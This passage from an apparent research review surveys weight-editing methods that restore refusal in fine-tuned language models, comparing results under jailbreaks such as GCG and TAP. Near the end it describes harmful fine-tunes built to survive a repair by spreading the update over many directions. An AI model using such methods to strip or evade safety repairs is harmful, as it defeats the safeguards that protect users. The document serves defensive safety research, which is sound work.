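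ROSI made all nine aligned models in the main experiment safer. The table shows five of them. Its measures are, in order, the share of safe answers on CatQA, the ASR on harmful jailbreaks from WildJailbreak, and the share of 512 Alpaca instructions that the model answered.

| Model | CatQA: before | After | WildJailbreak: before | After | Alpaca: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2% | 99.1% | 14.8% | 1.8% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
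| Llama-3.2-1B | 79.5% | 92.7% | 18.7% | 7.5% | 99.2% | 95.9% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 90.4% | 99.3% | 91.8% | 58.8% | 98.6% | 91.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.8% | 100% | 90.7% | 36.7% | 100% | 99.0% |
| Yi-6B | 81.3% | 99.5% | 89.4% | 44.6% | 99.6% | 97.7% |

MMLU scores changed by at most 0.6 points across the nine models. The two smallest models refused harmless instructions noticeably more often, and Alpaca contains few of the borderline requests that usually trigger over-refusal.

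ROSI was much less effective at restoring safety lost in fine-tuning. LoRA training on Dolly, a set of everyday instructions, lowered Llama-2-7B-Chat's share of safe answers on CatQA from 99.8% to 82.7%, and applying ROSI afterwards raised it only to 85.5%. Safe LoRA raised it to 95.5%. Applying ROSI before the LoRA training worked better, leaving 98.6% of answers safe after training. Abu Shairah and colleagues suggest that a rank-one update cannot easily recover safety representations once fine-tuning has disrupted them.

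They also tested ROSI on Dolphin models, which are trained to comply with harmful requests. To estimate $r$, they added a system prompt telling the model to refuse, then removed it before testing. The share of safe answers from the Qwen2.5-3B version rose from 50.0% to 86.0%. When they estimated $r$ without the system prompt, the share fell from 50.0% to 33.6%. The result depends on the choice of direction, and a model that has largely stopped refusing may not supply a good one.

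The refusal direction can sometimes come from another model. Abu Shairah and colleagues could swap the directions of Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B because the two models have residual streams of the same width.

| Model | Benchmark | Original ASR | With its own direction | With the other model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | HarmBench | 7.2% | 1.6% | 0.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | WildJailbreak | 81.2% | 43.9% | 34.5% |
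| Qwen2.5-32B | HarmBench | 18.4% | 12.2% | 12.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | WildJailbreak | 83.3% | 72.6% | 76.9% |

The smaller model did better with the larger model's direction than with its own. This is surprising, because two models of equal width don't necessarily use the same coordinates for the same things. The two Qwen models may have ended up with similar coordinates, or ROSI may tolerate a rather inaccurate direction. Repeating the test with random directions of the same length would help distinguish these explanations.

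### SPECTRA

ROSI mainly strengthens a model with its own direction. SPECTRA, the method that Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, propose, repairs a fine-tuned model with the refusal direction $r_1$ of the original aligned model:

1. Run harmful prompts through the fine-tuned model and collect the outputs $WX$ of a weight matrix in one layer.
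2. Apply SVD to these outputs and keep the strongest output directions, $U$. The projection onto them is $\Pi=UU^\top$, as in LSSF.
3. Amplify $r_1$ using only the projected part of the matrix:

$$W'=W+\alpha\,r_1r_1^\top\Pi W .$$

An output $h=Wx$ then becomes $h+\alpha\,(r_1^\top\Pi h)\,r_1$. SPECTRA changes at most two matrices, the attention and MLP outputs of a single layer. The published coefficients are only 0.01 to 0.1, but they don't determine the strength of the edit on their own. The formula as written does not normalize $r_1$, so the amplification also grows with the square of its length.

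Chhabra and colleagues chose the direction and the layer by testing several combinations on a Llama-2-7B-Chat model fine-tuned on medical data. They left out the projection and used the same coefficients in each test. GCG is an attack that searches for a string of tokens that, when added to a harmful request, gets the model to comply.

| Direction | GCG attack success: layer 13 | Layer 14 |
|---|---|---|
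| No edit | 31% | 31% |
| Original model's direction, $r_1$ | 4% | 20% |
| Fine-tuned model's direction, $r_2$ | 25% | 27% |
| Difference, $r_2-r_1$ | 4% | 18% |

The original direction, $r_1$, worked far better than the fine-tuned model's own direction, $r_2$, at layer 13, where the selection procedure had found $r_2$. However, the procedure took $r_1$ from the last token of the prompt and $r_2$ from the fifth-last. Chhabra and colleagues found that the edit with $r_1$ responded much more selectively to harmful prompts at the last token, so the advantage may come partly from the choice of token. The directions could also differ in length, which would make one edit stronger than the other at the same $\alpha$. A fairer comparison would take both directions from the last token and scale them to the same length.

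The difference $r_2-r_1$ protected just as well against GCG, but it raised the attack success rate on plain harmful requests from 0% to 3%. A low GCG success rate alone is therefore not good evidence that a direction represents refusal.

In the medical model, the refusal component that layer 13 wrote on harmful prompts was about a quarter smaller than in the original model. Almost all of this loss came from changes in the inputs that earlier layers supplied, rather than from changes to layer 13's own weights. SPECTRA therefore makes up for the weaker refusal signal without undoing the weight changes that weakened it.

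Chhabra and colleagues tested the full method, including the projection, on five fine-tuned models. Adversarial decoding changes how the model samples its answer, GPTFuzz rewrites known jailbreaks, and TAP uses another model to improve its prompts over many attempts. The last column covers harmful requests in the model's own field.

| Fine-tuned model | GCG | Adversarial decoding | GPTFuzz | TAP | Own field |
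|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, medicine | 31% → 6% | 18.4% → 9.6% | 8.8% → 0% | 22% → 0% | 28.8% → 11.6% |
| Llama-2, law | 66% → 43% | 29.6% → 23.2% | 15% → 13% | 58% → 0% | 17.0% → 6.5% |
| Llama-2, finance | 62% → 47% | 29.0% → 29.0% | 7.8% → 7.8% | 28% → 0% | 8.5% → 7.1% |
| Gemma-2, medicine | 36% → 0% | 9.4% → 5.6% | 68.6% → 7.0% | 36% → 0% | 20.0% → 5.4% |
| Gemma-2, finance | 66% → 1% | 49.2% → 16.0% | 64.7% → 0% | 8% → 10% | 71.8% → 7.0% |

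SPECTRA greatly improved both Gemma models, but the legal and financial Llama models still failed against more than 40% of the GCG attacks. All three Llama models already had an ASR of 0% on plain AdvBench requests before the repair, so their results mainly concern resistance to jailbreaks. The comparison leaves out the original models, so it doesn't show how much of the protection lost in fine-tuning came back.

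Scores on five general language tests fell by an average of 0.3 points. The financial Gemma model lost the most, and its score on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, fell from 91% to 86%. Scores in the models' own fields changed by between −2.2 and +3.3 points. On a test of long conversations, some scores moved by more than ten points, but in both directions and from a low starting level.

The method raised the refusal rate on 1,000 Alpaca instructions by an average of 0.2 points, compared with 7.5 for ROSI and 15.0 for SafeMERGE. But Chhabra and colleagues did not report how safe the other methods made these models, so the comparison doesn't show which method best trades off safety and utility.

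### SPECTRA on harmless prompts

Chhabra and colleagues argue that the projection keeps the edit largely inactive on harmless inputs by construction. The algebra doesn't guarantee this. Since

$$r_1^\top\Pi h=(\Pi r_1)^\top h ,$$

the projection only replaces $r_1$ with $\Pi r_1$ when the edit measures an output. The push is zero only if $h$ is perpendicular to $\Pi r_1$. As in LSSF, $\Pi$ comes from harmful prompts alone, so nothing forces harmless outputs to be perpendicular to it.

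The projection also keeps 2,096 of 4,096 directions for the medical and financial Llama models, and 3,096 for the legal one. Even a randomly oriented output would therefore keep about 51% of its squared length in the first two models and 76% in the legal one.

Chhabra and colleagues measured how selective the edit is by dividing the average size of $r_1^\top\Pi Wx$ on harmful prompts by its average size on harmless ones. The ratio was high at the last token but close to 1 at the fifth-last token, and the edited weights act at both. A high ratio also doesn't mean the edit is inactive on harmless prompts. Average sizes of 10 and 2 would give a ratio of 5, but an average of 2 might still matter.

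Some of the selectivity must come from $r_1$ itself, since it separates harmful from harmless prompts without any projection. On the medical Llama model, the edit reduced GCG success to 4% without the projection, and to 6% with the projection and coefficients about five times as large. The projection did not improve protection against this attack. It could still reduce side effects, but testing this would require skill and over-refusal scores for both versions at the same level of safety.

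The Alpaca results are good evidence that SPECTRA rarely makes a model refuse ordinary instructions, but weaker evidence about harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as those in XSTest. Chhabra and colleagues also used Alpaca prompts as the harmless examples when estimating the refusal direction, which makes Alpaca an easier test.

### LLM-VA

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-VA*, edit the relationship between two directions instead of amplifying one. At each layer, they train one linear classifier to separate harmless from harmful requests and another to separate requests the model answers from those it refuses. This gives a harmlessness direction $v_b$ and an answering direction $v_a$, which were nearly perpendicular in all 12 models they tested. Their edit changes an output $h$ to

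$$h'=h+\Big(\frac{\sigma_a}{\sigma_b}v_b^\top h-v_a^\top h\Big)v_a ,$$

where $\sigma_a$ and $\sigma_b$ measure the usual spread along each direction. The component along $v_a$ becomes a scaled copy of the component along $v_b$, so the layer favours answering only when it represents the request as harmless. Unlike amplification, this can reverse a component that has the wrong sign.

The F1 score, which combines refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, rose from 0.56 to 0.77 on average across the 12 models. The models kept 95.9% of their performance on general tasks and 91.6% on mathematics. But Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested on prompts that the original models had handled wrongly, which leaves out requests where the edit could introduce new mistakes. Results on five other benchmarks varied between models.

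How close the directions are to perpendicular may also depend on the prompts used to find them. If a model answered every harmless request and refused every harmful one, the two classifiers would have identical labels and should find the same direction. Zhang, Wang and colleagues included harmless requests chosen to provoke refusals, which makes the labels differ.

### How much of a safety vector acts through the refusal direction

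A full safety vector $\delta$ changes many matrices, and only part of its effect lies along $r$. For one matrix, the share of the activation change along $r$ on input $x$ is

$$\frac{(r^\top\delta_W x)^2}{\lVert\delta_W x\rVert^2},$$

where $\delta_W$ is the vector's part in that matrix and $r$ has length 1. A random change in a 4,096-dimensional residual stream would have an average share of about 0.02%. A small share could still have a large effect on refusal. The vector can also act indirectly, if a change in an early layer makes a later layer write more of $r$.

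Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, come close to measuring this. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse jailbreaks, fitted a linear map from its activations before training to its activations after training, and used SVD to find the main directions of the change. The strongest direction predicted refusal well in the later layers. Weaker directions responded to features of particular jailbreaks, such as fictional settings or references to ChatGPT.

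All the directions Pan and colleagues examined had almost no cosine similarity with the usual refusal direction $r$. These directions come from the input side of the SVD, so they describe which activations trigger the weight change. The output side would show where the change moves those activations. The low similarity therefore doesn't show that safety training works mostly outside $r$, since a safety vector could respond to fictional settings and still push activations entirely along $r$.

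In the synthetic models that Jain and colleagues studied, a single direction accounted for about 62% of the variance in activations on unsafe inputs after safety training, compared with 12% on safe inputs. This is consistent with one dominant refusal direction, although a direction with high variance may not be the one that controls refusal.

*Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) measures how far fine-tuning shifts activations along a safety direction on each harmful prompt. Training on reasoning moved activations away from that direction, and the prompts whose activations moved furthest also showed the largest loss of safety. This correlation is evidence that the direction plays a role in the damage, but it doesn't show what share of the damage lies along it.

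Refusal may also involve more than one direction. As *Minionese* (2026) summarises, Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of directions, each of which can control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for recognising harm and for refusing. A jailbreak could then suppress refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful.

Different directions can nevertheless have similar effects. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* estimated directions for 11 types of refusal, including refusals based on safety policies and on missing abilities. The directions differed, but steering along them produced a shared trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. The paper attributes this to a common core of features, with other features shaping the style of each type. A repair could therefore restore most refusals through the common core even if its estimate of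 $r$ were imprecise.

Glass and colleagues provide evidence that fine-tuning can restore refusal without undoing most of the weight edit that suppressed it. In five models, editing the weights to suppress the refusal direction lowered the average refusal rate from 90% to 6%. Ordinary fine-tuning on data with about 0.1% refusals then raised it to 61%, but reversed less than 1% of the edit. The models may have learned to refuse through other directions. They may also have learned to write to the same direction in response to different inputs, since fine-tuning changed the weights along it 2.9 times as much as along random directions. Glass and colleagues did not test whether the original direction still controlled the recovered refusals.

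A direct test would split a safety vector, matrix by matrix, into $rr^\top\delta_W$ and a remainder, then add each part separately to the same damaged model. The first part has rank one in each matrix. If it restored refusal as well as the full vector, the remainder could be left out, which would avoid most of the vector's effects on other skills. If the remainder worked just as well, the safety vector would have other ways to restore refusal, including indirect ones in which later layers write to $r$.

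## Transfer of safety vectors between fine-tunes, languages and models

Making a safety vector takes training and harmful data, so it would be convenient to make one and add it to many models. How well this works depends on how closely the models are related. In the table, "refitting" means adjusting the vector with data from the new model or language.

| Transfer between | Can the vector be added directly? | Results so far |
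|---|---|---|
| Fine-tunes of one model | Yes | Works without refitting, and refitting helps a little |
| Languages | Yes | Works partly without refitting; edits fitted to the new language also help, but unevenly |
| Versions of one model | Usually | Works without refitting for general skills, with little testing of safety |
| Sizes in one family | No | No demonstrated transfer of a full vector |
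| Architectures | Usually not | No demonstrated reuse; current methods make a new vector each time |

### Why equal shapes are not enough

Adding a safety vector to a model adds each number in the vector to one of the model's weights, so every matrix must have the same shape in the source and target models. A vector from an 8-billion-parameter model therefore cannot be added to a 70-billion-parameter model, even if the same company trained both on the same text.

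Two models can also have identical shapes but use their weights for different things. Suppose model A has two hidden units, the first active on harmful requests and the second on mathematics questions, and its refusal score is the weighted sum of their outputs. Model B computes the same function with the units in the opposite order. A safety vector made on model A adds 0.5 to the weight of the first unit, so adding it to model B would raise the refusal score on mathematics questions instead of harmful requests.

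| | Weight of unit 1 | Weight of unit 2 | Refusal score: harmful request | Refusal score: mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Model A plus the vector | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Model B | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Model B plus the vector | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Model B plus the reordered vector | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The vector makes model B refuse mathematics and doesn't change how it responds to harmful requests. Reordering the vector's entries to match model B's units fixes this. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (2025) applies this idea, known as re-basin, to move task vectors to a new release of a model without retraining or extra data. If the releases have different numbers of layers, the paper suggests removing layers from the deeper one or repeating the last block of the shallower one. Real models trained separately differ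 in more than the order of their units, so the match is only approximate.

Fine-tunes of one checkpoint inherit its ordering, but a vector can still lose its effect as they move apart. Let $\theta$ be the model on which someone made the vector $\delta$, and $\theta+c$ the new target. For small changes, the effect of the vector on an output $f(x)$ in the new target is about

$$\delta^\top\nabla f(x;\theta+c)\approx\delta^\top\nabla f(x;\theta)+\delta^\top H_f(x)\,c ,$$

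where $H_f$ contains the second derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. The first term is the effect in the original model. The second is the error from moving to a different one, and it tends to grow with the distance $c$.

### EnchTable

Bhardwaj and colleagues already reused one RESTA vector per training method across five fine-tunes, all with the same coefficient. *EnchTable* (2025) tries to make such reuse more reliable by changing both how the vector is made and how strongly it is added:

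1. Choose an aligned model with the same architecture as the target, called the surrogate.
2. Fine-tune a copy on 1,000 harmful questions with unsafe answers, using a linear approximation of the network,
$$f(x;\theta_{\text{harm}})\approx f(x;\theta_{\text{sur}})+(\theta_{\text{harm}}-\theta_{\text{sur}})^\top\nabla f(x;\theta_{\text{sur}}).$$
3. Subtract to get the safety vector, $\delta=\theta_{\text{sur}}-\theta_{\text{harm}}$.
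4. For each target, compute its task vector $\tau=\theta_{\text{tuned}}-\theta_{\text{base}}$ and set an overall coefficient, $\alpha=\beta\,\lVert\tau\rVert/\lVert\delta\rVert$, with $\beta=0.1$.
5. Give each layer $i$ an interference score $s_i$, and add $\alpha e^{-s_i}\delta_i$ to its weights.

The linear approximation follows from Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues' finding that linearised fine-tuning keeps tasks more separate. The fourth step scales the addition to a tenth of the length of the target's own task vector, whatever the length of $\delta$. This addresses a weakness of RESTA, whose fixed coefficient can produce additions of very different lengths.

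The interference score compares the strongest half of the singular directions in $\delta_i$ with those in $\tau_i$. It is zero if the two changes have perpendicular input or output directions, and rises as they overlap in both. A layer with a score of 0.7 receives about half its share of the safety vector.

The next table gives results for the version that changes only the attention layers. "Unsafe" is the average share of unsafe answers on four sets of harmful questions, and "skill" is the average score in the model's own field.

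| Target model | Unsafe: before | RESTA | EnchTable | Skill: before | RESTA | EnchTable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, code | 80.2% | 2.0% | 2.9% | 67.4% | 61.6% | 63.2% |
| Llama-3, mathematics | 47.1% | 4.2% | 0.9% | 59.7% | 44.3% | 57.8% |
| Llama-3, medicine | 10.9% | 23.3% | 0.3% | 73.7% | 61.7% | 70.1% |
| Llama-3, code (LoRA) | 27.3% | 27.6% | 5.1% | 60.1% | 60.1% | 59.5% |
| Qwen2.5, code | 32.4% | 5.6% | 5.4% | 68.3% | 66.2% | 72.6% |
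| Mistral, code | 64.8% | 64.5% | 15.0% | 40.6% | 40.6% | 43.6% |

The 10.9% for the medical model is the average of its four published results, although the paper prints 8.3%. The first three targets are public models trained by other people, and the method used no data from their fields. Changing the middle feed-forward layers instead worked even better on these three, with at most 1.9% of answers unsafe and almost no loss of skill in mathematics or medicine.

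RESTA's step seems to have been the wrong length for several models. RESTA barely changed either score on Mistral or the LoRA fine-tune, so the step was probably too short. On the medical model, it reduced both safety and skill, as too long a step would. Part of EnchTable's advantage may therefore come from choosing a better length. A fairer baseline would tune RESTA's coefficient, which sets the step length, for each model.

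The ablation on the code model tests the two changes separately. Adding the linearised vector without scaling left 80.6% of answers unsafe and did not change skill at all. The unscaled vector must have been very short, so scaling seems to have helped mainly by lengthening it. Scaling a vector from ordinary harmful fine-tuning still left 63.7% of answers unsafe and reduced skill to 57.7%. With both changes, only 2.9% of answers were unsafe and skill was 63.2%, which is good evidence that linear training improved the vector's direction.

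The useful range of $\beta$ was narrow. On the code model, the share of unsafe answers fell below that of Llama-3-8B-Instruct only for $\beta$ between about 0.10 and 0.14, and it started rising again above 0.12. The surrogate also had to be aligned. With the base model as the surrogate, 72.7% of answers remained unsafe, presumably because a base model has few refusals for harmful training to remove.

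### SafeGene

*SafeGene* (2026) makes a reusable LoRA adapter and adjusts its strength for each target. It first weakens the safety of a copy of an aligned model by fine-tuning the copy on 320 harmful examples. It then trains the adapter on this copy to imitate the original model's answers to harmful requests, with a penalty for losing ability on harmless ones.

Next, they choose which layers of the adapter to keep. If $\mu_h$ and $\mu_b$ are the average lengths of a layer's activations on harmful and harmless prompts, the layer's score is

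$$c=\max(\mu_h-\gamma\mu_b,\,0).$$

They keep the 70% of layers with the highest scores. For each new fine-tune, they freeze the adapter and refit only one coefficient per layer, starting from 1. The refit uses 64 harmful examples and 64 harmless ones from the target's own task.

They made one adapter for each of five models and applied it to four fine-tunes of that model, one each for classifying news, judging sentiment, recognising logical entailment and answering yes-or-no questions. The table averages the attack success rate (ASR) over three sets of harmful requests and accuracy over the four tasks.

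| Model | ASR: original | Fine-tuned | SafeGene | Accuracy: fine-tuned | SafeGene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.7% | 42.9% | 32.5% | 90.8% | 91.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.0% | 51.0% | 29.5% | 87.4% | 87.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28.6% | 41.9% | 32.6% | 87.8% | 87.5% |
| GLM-4-9B | 23.1% | 23.7% | 11.9% | 93.4% | 94.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 36.7% | 40.2% | 35.8% | 91.0% | 90.3% |

The adapter reversed most of the damage in every family and made two of the models much safer than they were before fine-tuning. But the absolute ASRs look unreliable. The main judge rated 42.9% of the answers from the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B unsafe, but another judge, Qwen3.5-Flash, flagged only 80 of 2,400 answers (3.3%) from the same four fine-tunes. Qwen3.5-Flash flagged 56 answers from the original model and 11 after the repair, so the adapter helped according to both judges.

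Refitting the coefficients contributed little. On the BeaverTails test set, the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B had an average ASR of 49.6%. Adding the selected layers with every coefficient fixed at 1 lowered it to 36.0%, and refitting lowered it to 34.6%, so about nine tenths of the improvement came from adding the layers without refitting. Refitting also raised accuracy by 0.1 to 0.9 points, which may justify the small amount of data it needs.

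All four tasks require short, fixed answers, which makes it easier to add refusals without hurting accuracy. A medical or programming assistant writes longer answers, so it would be a harder test. Neither *SafeGene* nor *EnchTable* measured over-refusal.

### Public fine-tunes with unknown training

A company that downloads a fine-tune often doesn't know how it was trained. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tested a patch for this situation. They estimated a safety direction in an aligned model, turned it into a rank-one weight update, and added the same update to public relatives of that model. In SPECTRA, Chhabra and colleagues also used an aligned model's direction to repair its fine-tunes, but they tuned the edit for each one.

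The Llama-3.2-1B group had eight targets, including the base version, a model with its refusals deliberately weakened, and models for programming and calling software tools. Their safety scores ranged from 17.5 points below the aligned model's to 6.2 points above it, and averaged 4.9 points below. The patch raised their average safety score by about 8.5 points, past the aligned model's. It hardly changed over-refusal or general ability, so it didn't restore the 9.5 points of general ability that the targets had lost on average.

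The four Qwen3-1.7B targets had not become less safe on average. The patch still made them safer than the aligned model, but its effect on over-refusal and general ability depended more on how Han and Takahashi estimated the direction. They estimated it from about 60% of the prompts in each benchmark and tested on the rest, so the results may be worse on unfamiliar kinds of harm.

### Transfer between languages

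A model can be much less safe in one language than in another even before fine-tuning. Bhardwaj and colleagues translated CatQA into Vietnamese and Chinese, had people correct the translations, and tested whether RESTA's English safety vector also worked in those languages. The table averages results from two Llama-2 fine-tunes, one trained on Chinese Alpaca and the other on English Alpaca.

| Language of the questions | Unsafe: original | LoRA | LoRA, repaired | Full | Full, repaired |
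|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2.2% | 34.6% | 14.3% | 31.4% | 8.2% |
| Vietnamese | 10.2% | 53.6% | 27.4% | 45.5% | 24.1% |
| Chinese | 15.3% | 55.1% | 37.8% | 51.9% | 27.4% |

After LoRA, the vector reversed 63% of the increase in unsafe answers in English, 60% in Vietnamese and 44% in Chinese. Much of its effect therefore carried over without refitting, but more than a quarter of the Vietnamese answers and more than a third of the Chinese ones remained unsafe. The last Chinese figure needs checking because it and the two results it is based on are identical to the Vietnamese LoRA results, which suggests a copying error.

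Huang and colleagues found that adding the chat vector after training on Chinese text and instructions produced a safer model than training the aligned Llama-2-Chat. The trained Llama-2-Chat gave unsafe answers to 14.5% of prompts about crime and 13.0% of those involving insults. When they trained the base model instead and then added the vector, the rates were 2.5% and 7.5%. Adding alignment last avoids the damage that further training would do to it.

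In *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, Liang, Wang and Wang (2026) fit a new weight edit to the weaker languages. They first look for "safety neurons", hidden units whose activations differ strongly between harmful and harmless prompts. Amplifying the English safety neurons reduced unsafe answers in several languages by varying amounts. Languages with a lot of training data, such as English and Chinese, shared more of these neurons with each other than languages with less data did.

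The edit tries to make harmful prompts in another language produce the same activations as their English versions. Let $X_h$ hold the inputs to a layer on harmful prompts in that language, $X_b$ the inputs on harmless prompts, and $D$ the gap between the English activations and the current ones. The method changes only the weights of the safety neurons, by the $\Delta W$ that minimises

$$\lVert X_h\Delta W-D\rVert_F^2+\gamma\lVert X_b\Delta W\rVert_F^2+\lambda\lVert\Delta W\rVert_F^2 .$$

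The first term closes the gap, the second discourages changes on harmless prompts, and the third keeps the edit small. Without a limit on the rank, the solution is

$$\Delta W=(X_h^\top X_h+\gamma X_b^\top X_b+\lambda I)^{-1}X_h^\top D .$$

A final SVD step reduces the rank, so the method needs no gradient training. The edit can be selective only if harmful and harmless prompts have different inputs. If the inputs were identical, then with $\gamma=1$ and a negligible $\lambda$, the edit would close half of the gap and change the harmless activations by the same amount.

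The next table shows how many of 313 harmful prompts received unsafe answers before and after the edit.

| Language | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 6 → 0 | 6 → 4 | 16 → 3 |
| Chinese | 61 → 27 | 9 → 3 | 12 → 5 |
| Vietnamese | 31 → 4 | 10 → 2 | 21 → 6 |
| Japanese | 149 → 81 | 79 → 34 | 39 → 9 |
| Bengali | 179 → 144 | 110 → 65 | 98 → 60 |
| Hebrew | 109 → 115 | 39 → 46 | 48 → 24 |

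The edit worked well in Vietnamese but much less well in Bengali, and it made both Llama models slightly less safe in Hebrew. Accuracy on multilingual mathematics fell by at most 0.4 points in these three models, but dropped from 7.8% to 5.3% in Qwen2-0.5B. Preference training in several languages was usually more effective than the edit on the Qwen models, and combining the two usually worked best.

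Another way of choosing the safety neurons worked at least as well. On Llama-3.2-1B, it gave an average ASR of 14.9%, compared with 17.5% for the original method. Liang, Wang and Wang did not compare either method with choosing neurons at random, so most of the effect could come from the fitted weight change rather than from which neurons were chosen.

### Newer versions of a model

When a developer releases a new base model, users may want to keep the alignment or skills they added to the old one. *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* (2025) took the instruction-tuning differences from Llama 3.0 and Llama 3.1 and added each to the other version's base model. The resulting models followed instructions well, often about as well as models instruction-tuned directly. These comparisons concern general abilities, so they don't show whether refusals transfer equally well.

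*PortLLM* (2024) similarly trained a task patch on one version of a model, continued that model's pretraining on other data, and added the old patch to the result. This worked in Mistral, Llama and Gemma models without new fine-tuning. According to the paper, it works because some terms in the ideal patch for the new version are small enough to ignore, which fits the approximation at the start of this section.

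The chat vector is the best safety evidence here, because its targets are also updated versions of a base model. In the Traditional Chinese experiment, the vector restored refusals in a model that had been further pretrained on 3.1 billion tokens. Huang and colleagues also moved vectors from other Llama-2 chat models and from Mistral. The Mistral target, Breeze, had a larger vocabulary, so they left out the input and output layers tied to it and halved the vector. With the vector added, Breeze scored 7.77 out of 10 for answering ordinary questions, above the 7.34 of its own instruction-tuned version. They did not report a safety test for this pair.

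A large update could still make the vector fail, as may have happened with Thakkar and colleagues' Qwen math model. Researchers could test this by adding the same vector to checkpoints taken throughout a long pretraining run and measuring when refusal stops improving.

### Different sizes and architectures

Models of different sizes usually differ in the shapes of their matrices and the number of layers. Abu Shairah and colleagues avoided this mismatch when they swapped refusal directions between two sizes of Qwen2.5, but a full safety vector contains much more than one direction.

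*EnchTable* describes its safety vector as compatible with different architectures, but it makes a new vector for each, using separate surrogates for Llama, Qwen and Mistral. Its results show that the method works in several families, but not that a vector made for one family works in another. *SafeGene* also makes one adapter per family and leaves transfer between architectures to future work.

Activations may allow transfer between models whose weights don't match. Han and Takahashi cite work that transfers steering between model families by learning a map between their activations. If $M$ maps the first model's activations to approximations of the second's, a refusal direction $r$ in the first becomes $Mr$ in the second. A weight edit such as amplification could then use $Mr$. Fitting $M$ requires running both models on the same prompts, so this would be transfer after refitting. It would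 carry over only the part of a safety vector that acts through that direction.

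## Restored safety under jailbreaks and further fine-tuning

Most of the results so far come from tests in which researchers send a repaired model a fixed list of harmful requests and count the refusals. The model may face harder conditions in use, where people may search for prompts that get past its refusals and its next owner may fine-tune it again.

### Three tests of a repair

Let $m(x;\theta)$ be a refusal margin, which is positive when a model with weights $\theta$ refuses the harmful request $x$ and negative when it answers.

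| Test | The model passes if |
|---|---|
| Plain harmful prompts | $m(x;\theta)>0$ |
| Attacks adapted to the repaired model | $m(x';\theta)>0$ for every version $x'$ of the request that the attacker finds |
| Further fine-tuning, which changes the weights by $\Delta$ | $m(x;\theta+\Delta)>0$ |

Testing with plain prompts shows only whether the margin is positive or negative. Two models with margins of 0.1 and 3 would both have an ASR of 0%, but an attack or a fine-tune that lowers the margin by 1 would make the first comply while the second still refused.

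Ma and colleagues merged mathematics LoRAs into Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Both looked fairly safe on plain requests, but the Qwen merges were more vulnerable to jailbreaks. The GCG attack raised the attack success rate on the Qwen merges from 10–24% to 28–38%, while the rate on the Llama merges stayed at 12% or below. Trying six public jailbreak templates on each request succeeded 66–76% of the time against the Qwen merges and 22–24% of the time against the Llama merges.

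GCG also raised the ASR of the unmerged Qwen model from 24% to 48%, so merging did not create this weakness. A repair that only restores a model's original behaviour could therefore leave it with the original's weakness to jailbreaks. Chhabra and colleagues saw a similar gap between plain requests and GCG attacks in their Llama fine-tunes.

### Which methods have faced which tests

According to Ma and colleagues, the experiments on RESTA, SafeMERGE, LED-Merging, MergeAlign and averaging used fixed prompts, while those on EnchTable also included dynamic attacks. The table below adds other methods and the test of further fine-tuning. Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025) designed one of these methods, LoX, to make an aligned model's safety last through later fine-tuning. A dash means there appears to be no published result.

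| Method | Fixed prompts | Adapted attacks | Fine-tuning after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| RESTA | Yes | – | – |
| Averaging with the original model | Yes | – | – |
| MergeAlign | Yes | – | – |
| SafeMERGE | Yes | – | – |
| Subspace-oriented model fusion | Yes | – | – |
| LED-Merging | Yes | – | – |
| Safe LoRA | Yes | Harmful fine-tunes made to survive a similar repair | – |
| EnchTable | Yes | Yes | – |
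| Constitutional adapters | Yes | Yes | – |
| SPECTRA | Yes | Yes | – |
| ROSI | Yes, including jailbreaks | – | Yes, but on an aligned model |
| LoX | Yes | – | Yes, but on an aligned model |

Two methods with the same entry may have passed tests of different difficulty. Seth and colleagues point out that researchers usually test a repair on their own damaged model, with their own judge and baselines.

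### Fine-tunes made to survive the repair

The entry for Safe LoRA refers to an attack made before the repair. Someone who knows how the next user will try to repair a model fine-tunes it on harmful data, then shares it. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee et al., 2026) studied this attack with a simple repair that removes the two strongest singular directions from each part of the fine-tuning update.

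On four models, the repair brought the refusal rate back to 76–100% after short LoRA fine-tunes of the attention layers, while removing two random directions never brought it above 26%. But ordinary changes to the training made the repair less effective on Llama-3.1-8B. With LoRA on all the main matrices, the repaired refusal rate fell from 99% of the original to 74%, and training for eight passes instead of three lowered it to 35%.

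Lee and colleagues attacked the repair by training the harmful update to spread over more directions, so the top two held about 15% of its energy instead of 60%. The repaired model then refused nothing. They also tried to predict failures from the singular values of each update, but their detector caught only 3 of 14.

One test of a projection similar to Safe LoRA compared it with simply shrinking the update by the same amount, a control that the original experiments lacked. After ordinary harmful training, the projection restored refusal better than shrinking did, so the choice of directions helped in that case. The projection had no advantage over shrinking against the two attackers who had prepared for a repair.

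### Is restored safety as easy to lose as the original?

There is a simple argument that a repaired model should lose its safety again just as easily:

1. A small fine-tune was enough to undo the original safety.
2. The repair puts back what that fine-tune removed.
3. The same safety should be equally easy to remove a second time.

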